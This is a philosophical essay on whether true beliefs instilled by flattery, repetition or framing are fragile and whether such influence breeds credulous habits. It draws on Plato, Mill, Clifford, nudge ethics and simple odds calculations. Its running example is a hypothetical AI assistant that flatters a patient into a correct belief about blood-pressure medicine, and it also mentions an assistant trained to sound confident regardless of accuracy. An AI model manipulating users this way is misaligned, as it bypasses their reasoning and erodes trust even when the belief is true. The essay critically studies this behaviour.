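# True Beliefs Installed by Non-Rational Influence: Are They Fragile, and Do They Teach Bad Habits?

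## What it means to bring about a true belief by non-rational means

Flattery, repetition, social pressure and well-chosen wording can all change what people believe without giving them any reason to believe it. Philosophers and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers mostly worry that such influence will lead people to believe something false. But the same methods can also produce true beliefs, and an AI system that talks with millions of people could use them for that purpose. There are two arguments that such influence has drawbacks even when the belief is true.

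Two patients doubt that their prescribed blood-pressure medicine lowers the risk of stroke. It does, and *The Effect of How Outcomes Are Framed on Decisions* (Carling, Kristoffersen and colleagues, 2010) gives a lower risk of stroke and heart attack as the main benefit of bringing high blood pressure down. Each patient takes her doubt to an AI assistant. The explaining assistant shows its user how many people had strokes in the trials, with and without the medicine, and answers her questions about side effects and whether the trials included anyone her age. The flattering assistant shows its user no results. It tells her that she obviously thinks hard about her health and that people like her tend to come round to the medicine, and it works the sentence "this medicine lowers the risk of stroke" into every reply. Everything it tells her is true. Both patients come to believe, correctly, that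 the medicine lowers the risk of stroke.

The explaining assistant uses rational persuasion. It changes what its user believes by offering evidence and argument that she can inspect and reject, and her being able to reject them is essential. In the Google DeepMind study *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) hold that rational persuasion succeeds only if the evidence withstands the person's own scrutiny. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, add that the person understands how and why her belief changed. If the trials had been tiny or badly run, this user could have found that out and kept her doubt.

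The flattering assistant uses non-rational influence, which changes what someone believes by means other than reasons that bear on whether the belief is true. Its compliments would have worked just as well for a useless pill. They are a non-evidential cue, a feature of a message or source, such as warmth or urgency, that influences what someone believes without bearing on whether the belief is true.

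Most real conversations mix rational and non-rational influence. In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that the two are hard to separate in practice. Their example is a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise but also shames the client's body. In such cases, a belief counts as installed if the person holds it mainly because of the non-rational influence, though people can disagree about whether a given case qualifies.

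### Manipulation without deception

Many people would call the flattering assistant manipulative. The word carries blame, and philosophers disagree about when it applies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most accounts into three families, which define manipulation as influence that bypasses a person's reason, tricks her into a faulty state of mind, or puts her under pressure that falls short of coercion. Non-rational influence is a wider category than any of these. Someone who dresses up for a job interview is trying to make an impression that one day's clothes hardly justify, but it would be odd to call that manipulation. The flattering assistant fits well enough under the narrower term "benevolent manipulation", which means non-rational influence that aims to give the person a true belief or to benefit her in some other way.

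Such influence need not be hidden, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes manipulation as influence without the person's full awareness or understanding. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, repeats a well-known counterexample in which an estate agent fills a house with the smell of fresh cookies. The smell can influence buyers even if they know what it is for. Likewise, the user can notice that an assistant is flattering her and still become more receptive to what it tells her.

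Unlike deception, manipulation doesn't have to aim at a false belief, and it can produce a true one. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll et al., 2023) finds broad agreement that a deceiver intends someone to believe what the deceiver takes to be false. Manipulation and deception are easy to equate, however. Simon (2026) comes close to doing so in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, when he contrasts persuasion, which gives people reasons, with manipulation, which works "by deceiving people".

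However, a speaker can deceive someone using only true statements. Carroll and colleagues imagine someone who wants to keep a traveller off a plane and tells him about real recent crashes, which together give a false impression of the danger of flying. The flattering assistant is not deceptive, because both its statements and the belief it aims to produce are true. Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, draws the same distinction in the document that sets out how it wants Claude to behave. The document prohibits creating false impressions, whether through lies or misleading emphasis, and separately prohibits influencing people's beliefs by means that bypass their rational agency. The flattering assistant violates only the second rule.

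Some manipulation works without telling the person anything, true or false. Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, retells a story about the psychologist B. F. Skinner, whose students supposedly paid attention to him only when he stepped toward the door, until he was lecturing from the hallway. Noggle uses such cases to pose a puzzle: if deceptive manipulation is wrong because it deceives, manipulation without deception must be wrong for some other reason.

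Someone brought to a true belief by non-rational means may still hold it for bad reasons. Two of the accounts in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describe this kind of fault. Claudia Mills describes the manipulator as offering bad reasons disguised as good ones. Massimo Renzo, who writes about action rather than belief, allows that a manipulated person may do what she has reason to do, but for the wrong reason. Similarly, the flattering assistant's user is right that a drug prevents strokes, but she has come to treat "people like me accept this" as a ground for thinking so, which is poor support.

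Researchers disagree about how deception and manipulation are related and where the border between them lies. Akbulut and colleagues and El-Sayed and colleagues treat deception as a special case of manipulation, so manipulation need not deceive anyone. The political theorist Robert Goodin held instead that all manipulation is deceptive. Cohen (2023), in *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?*, rejects both views and concludes that the concepts partly overlap. Fallis, in *Deceiving versus manipulating*, examines cases in which someone intentionally causes a false belief but may not count as deceiving.

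The medicine example assumes only that some manipulation is not deceptive, and of these views only Goodin's denies that. A defender of Goodin could say that the flattering assistant deceives its user about its purpose, if not about the drug. That may be true if the assistant conceals its purpose, but it is much less convincing if the assistant announces at the start that it hopes to win her over. A teenager who nags for a new phone likewise conceals nothing. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) defines manipulation as tricking people into harmful choices. Definitions like this one, which require harm, exclude the medicine example altogether.

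### Framing, vividness and trust in experts

Framing, the choice between equivalent ways of stating the same fact, is hard to classify as rational or non-rational influence. Carling and colleagues tested its effect on decisions about blood pressure medicine in a randomized trial run with the Norwegian Broadcasting Company. The 1,528 participants imagined being a 40-year-old man with newly diagnosed high blood pressure. Without treatment, about 70 in 1,000 such men would develop cardiovascular disease within ten years, and the researchers assumed that the medicine would cut this by a fifth, to 56. One group read how many men would avoid the disease with and without the medicine, and 55.9% of them chose the medicine. Another group read how many would get the disease, and 66.4% chose the medicine. After all the participants had seen every version, along with fuller information about the condition,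 only 46.9% chose it. The trial measured decisions, not beliefs about whether the drug works, so it is only indirect evidence about belief.

Other choices of wording change the information itself. "A fifth fewer" and "14 fewer in 1,000" both describe the effect in that trial, but anyone who hears only "a fifth fewer" does not learn how small the risk was to begin with. The review *What do we know about communicating risk?* cites findings that patients with high blood pressure rarely refused treatment when they heard the relative reduction. Refusals rose to 23% when they heard the absolute reduction, and to 56% when they heard the probability that they themselves would benefit. People who hear only the relative reduction are influenced partly by the lack of a number that an assistant could easily supply.

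Even an honest speaker must put one number before another. Some defenders of nudges, which steer people's choices without forcing them by changing how the options appear, infer that deliberately picking a frame cannot be manipulative. Others go further and say that a good frame can itself give a reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies to the first argument that passengers in a crowded subway car inevitably bump into one another, but this does not excuse a man who uses the crush to shove a rival for a job out of the door.

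Klenk separates innocent framing from suspect framing by asking why the speaker chose it. On his account, influence is manipulative when the aim of revealing reasons does not explain the speaker's choice of means. An assistant that picks the illness numbers because doing so sells more prescriptions fails this test, and one that shows both versions passes. The test can also apply to a machine's function, so nobody has to settle whether a machine has intentions. But it concerns the influencer, and different influencers can have the same effect on a patient. A doctor who uses the illness numbers out of habit and an assistant that uses them because they performed best may leave her with the same belief on the same basis, so questions about what happens to her belief afterwards require looking at what moved her.

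Vivid presentation of good evidence raises a different difficulty. Suppose the explaining assistant adds a film of a stroke patient learning to speak again. Graphic warnings about smoking are not obviously manipulative even when they tell people nothing new, and Anthropic counts an appeal to emotion as legitimate if it is accurate and relevant. The film accurately shows how bad a stroke is, but it is not evidence about whether this medicine prevents one. It can lead the user to take her risk as seriously as it deserves, which is what evidence should do, and can also make her more certain that the drug works, in which case it has acted as a non-evidential cue for that claim.

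A patient may also believe in the medicine without ever looking at a trial, because her cardiologist told her it works. Most people hold most of their medical beliefs this way. Klenk points out that people often accept testimony without conscious reasoning, and that it would be strange to call such testimony manipulation. The patient has a reason to trust her source, which is that cardiologists know about hearts. Her trust is also open to correction, since she would think again if she learned that the manufacturer was paying her cardiologist.

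The same cardiologist could also get the patient to agree through intimidation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a case from the medical ethicists Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King in which a doctor makes clear that he will be upset if the patient refuses a drug. The patient remains unconvinced but agrees to take it because of this pressure, not because of the doctor's expertise.

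### When confidence is evidence

Trust in experts shows that a cue can bear on the truth without being an argument. Confidence is the clearest example. A confident tone is evidence for a claim if the speaker sounds confident more often when right than when wrong. A listener should multiply her prior odds on the claim by the ratio P(confident | claim true) / P(confident | claim false).

Suppose a doctor sounds sure in 80% of the cases where a claim is true and 20% of the cases where it is false. Sounding sure is then four times as likely when the claim is true, so a patient who began at even odds should move to 4 to 1, or 80%, when the doctor sounds sure. Now suppose an assistant's training has rewarded it for sounding sure, so that it does so 95% of the time whether or not the claim is true. Its confidence should not change her estimate, even though its words may match the doctor's exactly.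 Anthropic asks Claude to avoid conveying more or less confidence than it has. If a model managed this and was usually right when it was sure, its confidence would be evidence that its claims were true.

Klenk argues that relying on a mental shortcut is rational when its cue correlates with the truth. He also doubts that anyone could recognise manipulation from the text alone, since "you promised to give it to me!" may be a guilt trip or a fair complaint.

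Whether the flattering assistant's cues are evidence also depends on the particular claim and setting. "People like you" is good evidence if it means that the trials included people of the patient's age and blood pressure, but not if it means people with her good sense. Ten reports of a benefit are strong evidence if they come from ten independent trials, but very weak evidence if they are the same sentence repeated ten times. The user usually cannot see how strongly a cue supports a claim and has to guess from experience with other speakers. A patient who has reasonably learned to trust a doctor's firm tone may carry that trust over to an assistant whose tone is no guide to whether it is right.

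### Two arguments about consequences

According to the fragility argument, beliefs installed by non-rational influence are poorly connected to the rest of what a person knows, hard to defend and easy to reverse. Suppose an assistant flatters a user into believing, correctly, that a medicine works. She can't answer a sceptical friend who asks how anyone knows that it works, and a later flatterer could talk her out of the belief.

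The habit argument holds that non-rational influence trains people to respond to cues that aren't evidence. A user who has got used to accepting medical claims because they are delivered warmly and repeatedly will be easier for a hostile system to deceive in the same way.

The fragility and habit arguments are both predictions about the later effects of non-rational influence, and either could be wrong. For example, evidence might be unable to shift a belief that never rested on it. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish the harm that manipulation does as a process, by subverting a person's deliberation, from harm in its outcome. Process harm is present by definition whenever manipulation is, but later effects have to be tested. To test fragility, researchers could bring two groups to the same true belief, one through trial results and the other through flattery, and then expose both to counter-manipulation,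 meaning later non-rational influence that pushes the belief the other way. To test the habit argument, they would need to have the same friendly voice deliver a new, false claim.

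## The argument that such beliefs are easy to lose

The idea that people easily lose true beliefs they have no reasons for goes back to Plato's *Meno*, a dialogue from about 380 BCE. Socrates compares a guide who knows the road to Larisa with one who has never been there but has a correct opinion about which road to take. Both get their followers to Larisa, so Meno wonders why anyone should prize knowledge above correct opinion. Socrates answers by comparing true opinions to the statues of the sculptor Daedalus, which could move, according to legend. He says that an untied statue is worth little because it will run away, and that true opinions also run away until their owner ties them down with "causal reasoning" (W. R. M. Lamb's 1924 translation).

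The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Value* explains that knowing why a belief is true could help someone keep it, because she is less likely to forget it and can answer doubts about it. If a neighbour says the blood-pressure medicine is useless, the informed patient, whose assistant showed her the trial results, can recall how many people had strokes with and without it, while the flattered patient can recall only that her assistant thought well of her.

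Socrates says little about what kind of account will hold a belief in place. Axtell, in *Epistemic Value, Duty, and Virtue*, suggests that it could be reasons the believer can find on reflection, or an explanation of why she didn't reach the truth just by luck. A patient who takes her cardiologist's word may have only the explanation, while the flattered patient has neither the explanation nor the reasons.

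Scholars disagree about whether Plato meant that knowledge lasts longer than true opinion. Bjelde (2022), in *The Stability of Knowledge*, argues that readers who think Socrates meant this have misunderstood both Meno's question and Socrates' answer. Socrates says that he is only conjecturing, although he is sure that knowledge and correct opinion differ. Whether beliefs without reasons are easier to lose does not depend on what Plato meant.

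### Theft, force and sorcery

In Plato's *Republic* (Paul Shorey's 1930 translation), Socrates says that people give up false beliefs willingly, when they learn better, but lose true ones against their will. He compares the ways this happens to theft, force and sorcery. Theft covers forgetting a belief and being argued out of it without noticing. Force covers changing one's mind because of pain or suffering, and sorcery covers changing it because of pleasure or fear. An assistant that charmed or frightened a patient out of taking her medicine would be using sorcery in this sense.

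Socrates wants the rulers of his ideal city to be able to resist all of this. He would test candidates from childhood by exposing them to fears and pleasures, as trainers lead colts towards noise to see whether they shy. He would choose those who never lose the conviction that they must do what is best for the city.

In the *Republic*, however, Plato seems to have thought that a belief could last without any argument behind it, given enough preparation and time. He compares the education of the city's soldiers to dyeing wool. Dyers who want a colour to survive washing choose white wool and treat it carefully before they dip it. Music and physical training likewise prepare the soldiers to absorb the lawgiver's beliefs about what to fear, so that pleasure, pain, fear and desire can't wash these beliefs out. The soldiers need not be able to prove these beliefs. Socrates also proposes a founding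 myth that he openly calls a lie. Glaucon, who is talking with him, doubts that the first citizens would believe it but expects their descendants to. A few conversations with a flattering assistant provide much less preparation and time.

### Dead dogma

In *Of the Liberty of Thought and Discussion*, the second chapter of *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argues that if nobody challenges a widely accepted opinion, people will hold it as "a dead dogma, not a living truth", even if it is true. They won't know the grounds for it or be able to defend it against even superficial objections. When such beliefs are eventually discussed, they tend to give way before "the slightest semblance of an argument".

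Mill immediately allows that the opinion may instead survive as a prejudice that no argument can change. He objects to this too, because someone who holds a truth in this way does not know it. His case against dead dogma therefore doesn't depend on its being easy to lose, though the fragility argument uses only that prediction.

Mill also wants people to be able to answer objections to their beliefs, as well as give evidence for them. He makes an exception for geometry, where the proofs are enough because nothing can be said on the other side. In morals, politics and the business of life, he thinks three-quarters of the argument for any disputed opinion consists of answering what appears to support a rival one. He praises Cicero for studying his opponent's case at least as hard as his own, and he wants people to hear objections from those who actually believe them.

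This requirement complicates any simple contrast between evidence and flattery. An assistant that shows a patient only the favourable trial results may give her good reasons but no answer for a friend who stopped taking the drug because it made him dizzy. She is better off if the assistant also answers her questions about side effects, and Mill would also want her to listen to the friend.

### Four kinds of fragility

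A belief can be fragile because it is unconnected to the holder's other beliefs, because the holder can't defend it, because the same kind of cue that produced it could reverse it, or because the holder would give it up on learning where it came from. A belief can have one of these weaknesses without the others. Plato and Mill touch on most of them.

On this argument, an isolated belief is easy to lose because it has few links to the holder's other beliefs. The informed patient connects the medicine with what she knows about blood pressure, strokes and people of her age. If she stopped believing in the medicine, she would have to find another explanation for the trial results. The flattered patient could drop the same belief without changing anything else she thinks about medicine. In a later book of *The Republic*, twenty-year-old students bring together subjects they learned piecemeal as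 children and see how they relate. Glaucon calls this the only kind of knowledge that takes lasting root.

Isolation can also protect a belief. Mill complains that most Christians of his day assent to maxims about poverty and forgiveness but look to custom when they decide how to act. Yet these isolated beliefs had lasted for centuries. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce suggests one reason in *The Fixation of Belief* (1877). An authority can't control people's opinions on every subject, but Peirce thinks this doesn't weaken its control as long as people don't let one opinion influence another. If a belief doesn't depend on a person's other beliefs, discovering that those are false need not undermine it.

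A defenceless belief is one whose holder can't answer objections to it. Suppose a friend tells both patients that the medicine only improves the reading on a monitor. The informed patient can reply that the trials counted strokes. The flattered patient has no such reply, though she might say that experts have surely dealt with the point. Mill grants, for the sake of argument, that ordinary people may leave hard objections to specialists. But he says they still need rational assurance that someone has answered the objections, and the objectors must be free to say if the answers fail. A patient who knows that her cardiologist reads the research has some such assurance, but compliments provide none. Even so, someone who shrugs off objections can keep a defenceless belief for life.

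In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Steve believes that the Yankees are a good baseball team because he likes their pinstriped uniforms, while Yolanda believes it because she knows their statistics. Both are right, and they would do equally well betting on the team. But if the Yankees switched to ugly uniforms, Steve would lose his only reason for the belief, while Yolanda would still have hers. The flattered patient resembles Steve. A second assistant could reverse her belief by telling her that independent-minded people like her don't take pills for the rest of their lives. This compliment would be as good a reason to reject the medicine as the first one was to accept it.

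Finally, a person may give up a belief when she finds out how she acquired it, even if nobody presents her with a rival claim. For example, a patient might read that the company behind her AI assistant had trained it to compliment people until they agreed, and recognise her own conversation in the description. She might then drop the belief and also stop trusting the assistant about everything else.

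### A worked example in odds

We need another premise to conclude from the comparison with Steve that beliefs built on cues are easier to reverse than beliefs built on evidence, as a calculation with invented numbers shows.

Suppose both patients start at even odds, or 50%, that the medicine lowers the risk of stroke. The trial results multiply the informed patient's odds by 9, and the flattery multiplies the flattered patient's odds by 9, so both are now at 9 to 1, or 90%. These multipliers describe how far each patient actually moves, even though the compliments should have left the flattered patient at 50%.

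Now suppose a second assistant flatters both patients toward the opposite belief, which divides their odds by 9. Both fall from 9 to 1 to even odds, so the informed patient loses her true belief as completely as the flattered one, even though she had good reasons for it.

The fragility argument therefore depends on the premise that having reasons weakens the counter-cue. This is plausible, because someone who remembers the trial results may notice that the second assistant never mentions them. Suppose the counter-cue divides the informed patient's odds only by 3. Her odds fall from 9:1 to 3:1, so her confidence falls from 90% to 75%, while the flattered patient's still falls to 50%. This gap of 25 percentage points comes entirely from the added premise. If the first round of flattery had made the flattered patient wary of compliments, the counter-cue might divide her odds by 3 as well, and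 there would be no gap.

Reasons should not protect a belief in this way against good evidence. Suppose that, instead of being flattered, the informed patient learns that a large new trial found no benefit, and that this result justifies dividing the odds by 9. The patient's confidence should then fall from 90% to 50%. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, someone who believes something for good reasons will tend to change her mind when she meets good reasons against it. In the fragility argument, a loss of confidence counts against a belief only when something other than evidence causes it.

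The patients' beliefs can diverge even without a counter-cue. Suppose both are at 90%, as before, and someone tells each of them what changed her mind. The flattered patient learns that it was flattery, and if she removes its effect entirely, she divides her odds by 9 and returns to 50%. The informed patient learns that it was the trial results, which she has no reason to discount, so she stays at 90%.

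| What happens | Flattered patient | Informed patient |
|---|---|---|
| The first assistant persuades her | 90% | 90% |
| A counter-cue then affects both equally | 50% | 50% |
| A counter-cue has less effect on someone with reasons | 50% | 75% |
| She learns what persuaded her, with no counter-cue | 50% | 90% |

The last row also assumes that people who learn that a cue moved them undo all of its effect. If the flattered patient undoes only part of it, so that the flattery still triples her odds, she remains at 75%.

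Reasons can also help someone recover lost confidence. If the informed patient has fallen to 75% and then sees that the second assistant was only flattering her, she can set its influence aside and return to 90%. The flattered patient could set the second assistant's compliments aside too. But if she did so because compliments aren't evidence about medicine, she would also have to set aside the first assistant's compliments, which would leave her at 50%.

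### Discovering the flattery

Peirce gives an early and careful description of how a belief can collapse when its holder discovers what caused it. He writes that some people really begin to doubt a belief once they see that something "extraneous to the facts" determined it, so that it ceases to be a belief. He contrasts this with merely admitting in words that the belief is doubtful. For example, a patient could agree that compliments were a silly reason to believe in a drug and still take it with as much confidence as before.

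Peirce says this only of "some people", among whom he counts his readers, and does not expect it of most. He thinks that where an institution teaches a doctrine and suppresses its rivals, the doctrine changes so slowly that each person's belief stays fixed for life. Doubt begins with a few individuals who notice that people in other countries and ages have believed otherwise, and who realise that they would have too with a different upbringing.

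How far a reasonable person's confidence should fall depends on whether she takes the flattery as evidence against the belief. Learning that flattery produced a belief removes its support but is not, by itself, evidence that the belief is false, so the flattered patient should return to 50%, where she started. However, she may wonder why an assistant with good evidence would resort to compliments. If she thinks assistants are twice as likely to use flattery when a claim is false as when it is true, her odds drop from even to 1 to 2, or about 33%. She would then honestly conclude that the medicine probably doesn't work, even though it does.

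Plato tells a story in *The Republic* about a similar discovery. A boy grows up in a wealthy family surrounded by flatterers. While he believes that the couple raising him are his parents, he respects them more than the flatterers. Then he learns that they are not, and he can't find his real parents. He loses respect for the couple, and the flatterers gain great influence over him. Socrates compares the boy to a young man who learned principles of justice and honour in childhood. Clever arguments refute each answer the young man gives until he no longer believes the principles. Unable to find the truth for himself, he takes up whatever way of life flatters his desires.

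The comparison is inexact because the boy discovers where his attachment came from, while the young man's trouble starts when he meets arguments he can't answer. But in both cases, losing an old authority makes the person more open to flatterers. If the same happened with AI systems, a patient who stopped trusting one flattering assistant might be more easily taken in by the next.

Whether the user would stop trusting the assistant depends on what she trusted it to do. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier proposes that a morally decent trust relationship should be able to continue without threats against the trusted party and without that party successfully covering up breaches of trust. An assistant that could keep its user's trust only by hiding how it persuades her would fail this test. But Baier accepts that a relationship that fails the test can last a long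 time if the cover-up is skilful.

Baier's account also suggests why people might still trust a benevolent manipulator after discovering the manipulation. She thinks it makes sense to trust someone who looks after what you care about, even if you don't fully understand or approve of how they do it. Trust breaks down when you suspect that they care about something that conflicts with your aims. A patient who mainly wants to avoid a stroke may forgive an assistant that flattered her into taking an effective drug, while one who wants to make up her own mind about her treatment has a better reason to feel betrayed.

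If she stops trusting the assistant, she may also begin to doubt what it told her without flattery, such as its advice about doses and which painkillers to avoid, even if it explained these honestly. The informed patient runs some risk of this too, since she relied on her assistant to report the trial results accurately. But she can look up the trials, and if the numbers match, she can keep her belief even if she no longer trusts the assistant.

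If an assistant says from the start that it intends to win its user over with compliments, she has no hidden influence to discover later. If the compliments work anyway, only isolation, defencelessness or reversal could make her belief fragile.

### Which premises need evidence

Very little of the argument is true by definition. The definition of an installed belief implies only that if its holder sets the influence aside, she needs other grounds to justify her confidence. This is a claim about what supports her belief, and no experiment could refute it.

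The definition does not imply any of the four weaknesses. The belief may not even be defenceless. A patient might have read the trial results without much interest, come to believe in the medicine because an assistant flattered her, and later cite those results to a sceptical friend, although they were not what persuaded her. Her belief might not be isolated either, since she may have tied it to her image of herself as a sensible person or built a daily routine around the pills.

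Restricting whom the argument covers can make it look more secure. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The value of knowledge* names Timothy Williamson as a recent defender of the view that knowledge is more stable than mere true belief. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, citing Williamson's work from 2000, describes a version of this defence that claims greater stability only for people whose cognitive faculties are in good working order. The restriction is meant to exclude dogmatists, who cling to beliefs without good evidence. The Internet Encyclopedia objects that some healthy faculties may serve survival rather than accuracy. If every sudden noise firmly convinced an animal that a predator was near, the animal would usually be wrong, but the mechanism could still keep it alive. In any case, an AI system also talks to many people whom the restriction would exclude.

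For those people, researchers need to test whether having reasons makes a counter-cue weaker, whether people who discover that a cue influenced them undo its effect, and whether their distrust spreads to the source. Each test needs a comparison with beliefs that rest on evidence, because people lose those too. Mill observed that people forget the grounds for an opinion when nobody disputes it. A year after her conversation, the informed patient may remember that the medicine works but none of the trial results, and she may then be no better protected against a counter-cue than the flattered patient.

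## The argument that such influence forms bad habits

Even if a flattered patient never loses her true belief about the medicine, the flattery may change how she judges the next claim. The English mathematician W. K. Clifford gives an early version of this argument in *The Ethics of Belief* (1877). He imagines a shipowner who suspects that his old ship is unsafe, talks himself out of his doubts and lets it sail full of emigrants, and it sinks. Clifford then supposes that the ship was sound, so that the owner's belief was true. He judges the owner just as guilty, because he thinks guilt depends on how the owner came by the belief.

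Clifford also thinks that whenever people let themselves believe something for unworthy reasons, they become worse at doubting and weighing evidence. He compares this to theft. Stealing money may do no harm if the owner doesn't miss it or would have spent it badly, but it still makes the thief dishonest. In the same way, a belief accepted on too little evidence may be true and harmless, but accepting it makes the believer credulous. Clifford fears that a whole society could "lose the habit of testing things and inquiring into them". He adds that credulous people encourage liars, because the friends of a man who believes whatever comforts him will learn to tell him comforting things.

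Clifford offers no evidence that a badly supported belief weakens anyone's judgement. His shipowner also differs from the flattered patient, because he knowingly pushed his doubts aside and so practised ignoring doubts. The patient may not have noticed that the compliments affected her, so it is less obvious what she has practised.

### Does steering people build character?

Recent writers on this question mostly discuss nudges. Bovens (2008), in *The Ethics of Nudge*, considers a school cafeteria that puts the healthy food first because students tend to take what they see first. He asks whether a student who takes the healthy snack now really prefers it. He thinks this depends on whether the choice fits with her other preferences and whether she would make it again in a cafeteria where nobody had arranged the food to influence her.

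Repeated nudges might help or harm a person in the long run. She may get used to healthy food, discover that she likes it, or come to think of herself as someone who eats well. But Bovens also worries about "infantilisation", in which people take less and less responsibility for their own welfare. He compares this to a teacher who raises her voice. The children listen at first, but she may have to shout louder each time, and more of them might have listened if she had never started. He leaves it to researchers to find out which effect is more common, and warns that this will be difficult, because even if countries with more paternalistic policies had less responsible citizens, the irresponsibility might have led to the policies.

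In the hopeful version of the cafeteria case, a student who is nudged to eat fruit every day gets into the habit of eating fruit, which is the habit the nudge was meant to encourage. When an assistant uses flattery to get a patient to believe something about one drug, however, the patient gets practice in agreeing with whoever compliments her, and she could carry that habit over to any subject.

### When following the cue pays off

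The habit of accepting such influence could form simply because it works. An assistant compliments its user and tells her something true. The compliment makes her readier to believe the claim, so she accepts it without checking. Acting on it goes well, which gives her a little more reason to accept the next claim that comes with a compliment. If the assistant had used flattery to spread falsehoods, acting on some of them would have gone badly and she might have learned to be suspicious, but a benevolent manipulator never gives her that experience.

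*Can Epistemic Paternalistic Practice Make Us Better Epistemic Agents?* (Fratantonio, 2024) describes a similar case. Jenny believes whatever she reads in a book, so fantasy novels have convinced her that unicorns exist. Her parents take away all her books except the history books. Jenny now learns true things about the past, and Fratantonio thinks it is plausible to call this knowledge, since her beliefs rest on good evidence and could not easily have been wrong. But she is still gullible. Fratantonio concludes that giving students knowledge and making them better thinkers may require different kinds of teaching.

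Jenny's case doesn't quite support the habit argument, which requires her to become more gullible, not just stay as gullible as she was. But her parents may also have made her more gullible by keeping only history books in the house, because believing whatever she read always gave her true beliefs.

A calculation shows how strong such a habit could become in someone who learns sensibly from experience. Suppose a user wants to know how often claims that come with flattery are true. She starts with a uniform prior, which means that she treats every possible rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After she has seen *s* of these claims turn out true and *f* turn out false, her estimate that the next one is true should be

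(*s* + 1) / (*s* + *f* + 2).

Before she has seen any, this gives 1/2. If 95 of the first 100 are true, it gives 96/102, or about 94%.

Now suppose that every flattering claim from this point on is false, and that she finds this out each time. After *n* false claims, her estimate is 96 / (102 + *n*), which falls to exactly one half after the 90th. So she thinks each of those 90 claims is more likely true than false when she hears it.

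She would recover much faster if she counted only the last twenty cases. If all twenty were true, her estimate is 21/22, or about 95%. After eleven failures, only nine of the last twenty were true, so her estimate is 10/22, or about 45%. If one of the original twenty was already a failure, ten more may be enough to lower her estimate that far. Forgetting old successes protects her, but an unlucky run could also make her distrust a cue that is still reliable.

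Both calculations assume that she notices the failures. If she never does, no number of them will lower her estimate. This could easily happen with medical claims, since a patient who has no stroke can't tell whether her medicine prevented one. The problem is even worse if she counts every failure she misses as a success. If she then notices three-quarters of the failures, her estimate falls below one half only after about 180 false claims, and if she notices half or fewer, it never does.

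This user has reasoned well throughout. The cue was right 95% of the time, and she believed it about that often. She gets into trouble when the cue stops being reliable, because her long record of good experiences makes her slow to notice. So the habit need not be the defect of character that Clifford had in mind, and lessons in logic might not cure it. She would do better to learn to watch for changes in who is using the cue and why. Experiments are needed to find out whether real people learn from cues in this way.

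### Skills that go unused

A user who keeps getting true answers without checking them also has less reason to check. She stops looking up trials or asking who ran them. If she then gets worse at checking, it takes more effort, which gives her another reason not to do it.

In *Epistemic Vices in a Non-Ideal World*, Meehan (2024) makes this case against epistemic nudges, which are meant to lead people to true or justified beliefs. Her example is Harry, who gets all his news from unreliable websites and papers. His flatmate offers him a cheap subscription to a trusted newspaper, warns him about his usual sources and leaves neutral news programmes on the television. Harry may end up with better beliefs, but Meehan thinks he remains closed-minded. She compares him to a glass vase in bubble wrap, which will break as easily as ever once the wrapping comes off.

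Meehan goes further and argues that constant nudging can make people worse thinkers. She builds on work by the philosopher Evan Riley, who describes university advisers steering undecided students towards courses that suit them. Riley objects that the students lose a chance to practise reasoning about their own futures. Meehan adds that people who already reason well can lose the ability through disuse. She calls the result epistemic laziness, a term she takes from Ian Kidd, who defines it as a culpable failure to acquire or use the abilities that inquiry requires. The word "culpable" may be too harsh for the flattered patient, who could lose the skill of checking without being to blame if she had no idea that her assistant was influencing her.

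Fratantonio finds these two criticisms hard to combine. She asks why nudges that are too superficial to cure Harry's closed-mindedness should be powerful enough to make him lazy. And if nudges can worsen people's dispositions, perhaps they can also improve them.

Meehan has a partial answer, because she raises the worry about laziness for the case in which nudges do have deeper effects. A better answer is that a nudge can weaken a skill indirectly, by removing the occasions for using it. A driver who always follows a satnav, for example, may lose her sense of direction because she never has to find her own way.

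Fratantonio's point that nudges could also improve people is harder to dismiss. She mentions the picture of a fly in some urinals, which gets men to pay attention to their aim, and suggests that teachers could look for nudges that prompt students to ask why they believe what they do. An assistant might end its answers by asking, "How could you check this?" That would give users practice at checking claims, whereas a compliment gives them no reason to look at the evidence.

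### A model of growing errors

Binder and Lades (2014), in *Autonomy-enhancing Paternalism*, use an economic model to show how help of this kind could leave someone worse off. The model is about junk food rather than belief. In it, a consumer gives too little weight to the harm that junk food will later do to her health. This weight, β, is 1 for someone who takes the harm fully into account and less than 1 for someone biased towards the present.

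The following numbers are invented. Suppose that a student's *x*th portion of junk food in a month gives her pleasure worth 13 − *x*, costs her 1 in money and does harm worth *x* to her future health. She keeps eating until the pleasure of another portion no longer exceeds its cost as she sees it, which happens when

13 − *x* = 1 + β*x*.

If she took the harm fully into account, she would eat 6 portions. With β at 1/2, she eats 8. The cafeteria then moves the junk food to a less attractive spot, which makes each portion seem 3 units less enjoyable than it is. She now eats 6, the right amount.

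| Situation | Weight on future harm (β) | Portions |
|---|---|---|
| She takes the harm fully into account | 1 | 6 |
| She is biased towards the present | 1/2 | 8 |
| She is equally biased, but the cafeteria nudges her | 1/2 | 6 |
| Her bias has grown and the nudge has gone | 1/5 | 10 |

The nudge works because two errors cancel out. The student underrates the harm, and now she also underrates the pleasure. She has no reason to notice her bias, since she is eating the right amount, and she gets less practice in restraining herself. Binder and Lades suggest that her bias might therefore grow. If β falls to 1/5 and she moves to a school that doesn't nudge her, she will eat 10 portions, more than she ate before the nudge.

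Binder and Lades suppose that β might fall, but the model doesn't show that it will. They say that only further research can settle whether nudges make such errors worse. They recommend working on β itself, for example by telling people about their bias and teaching them to plan around it, because people can take those lessons to a new school.

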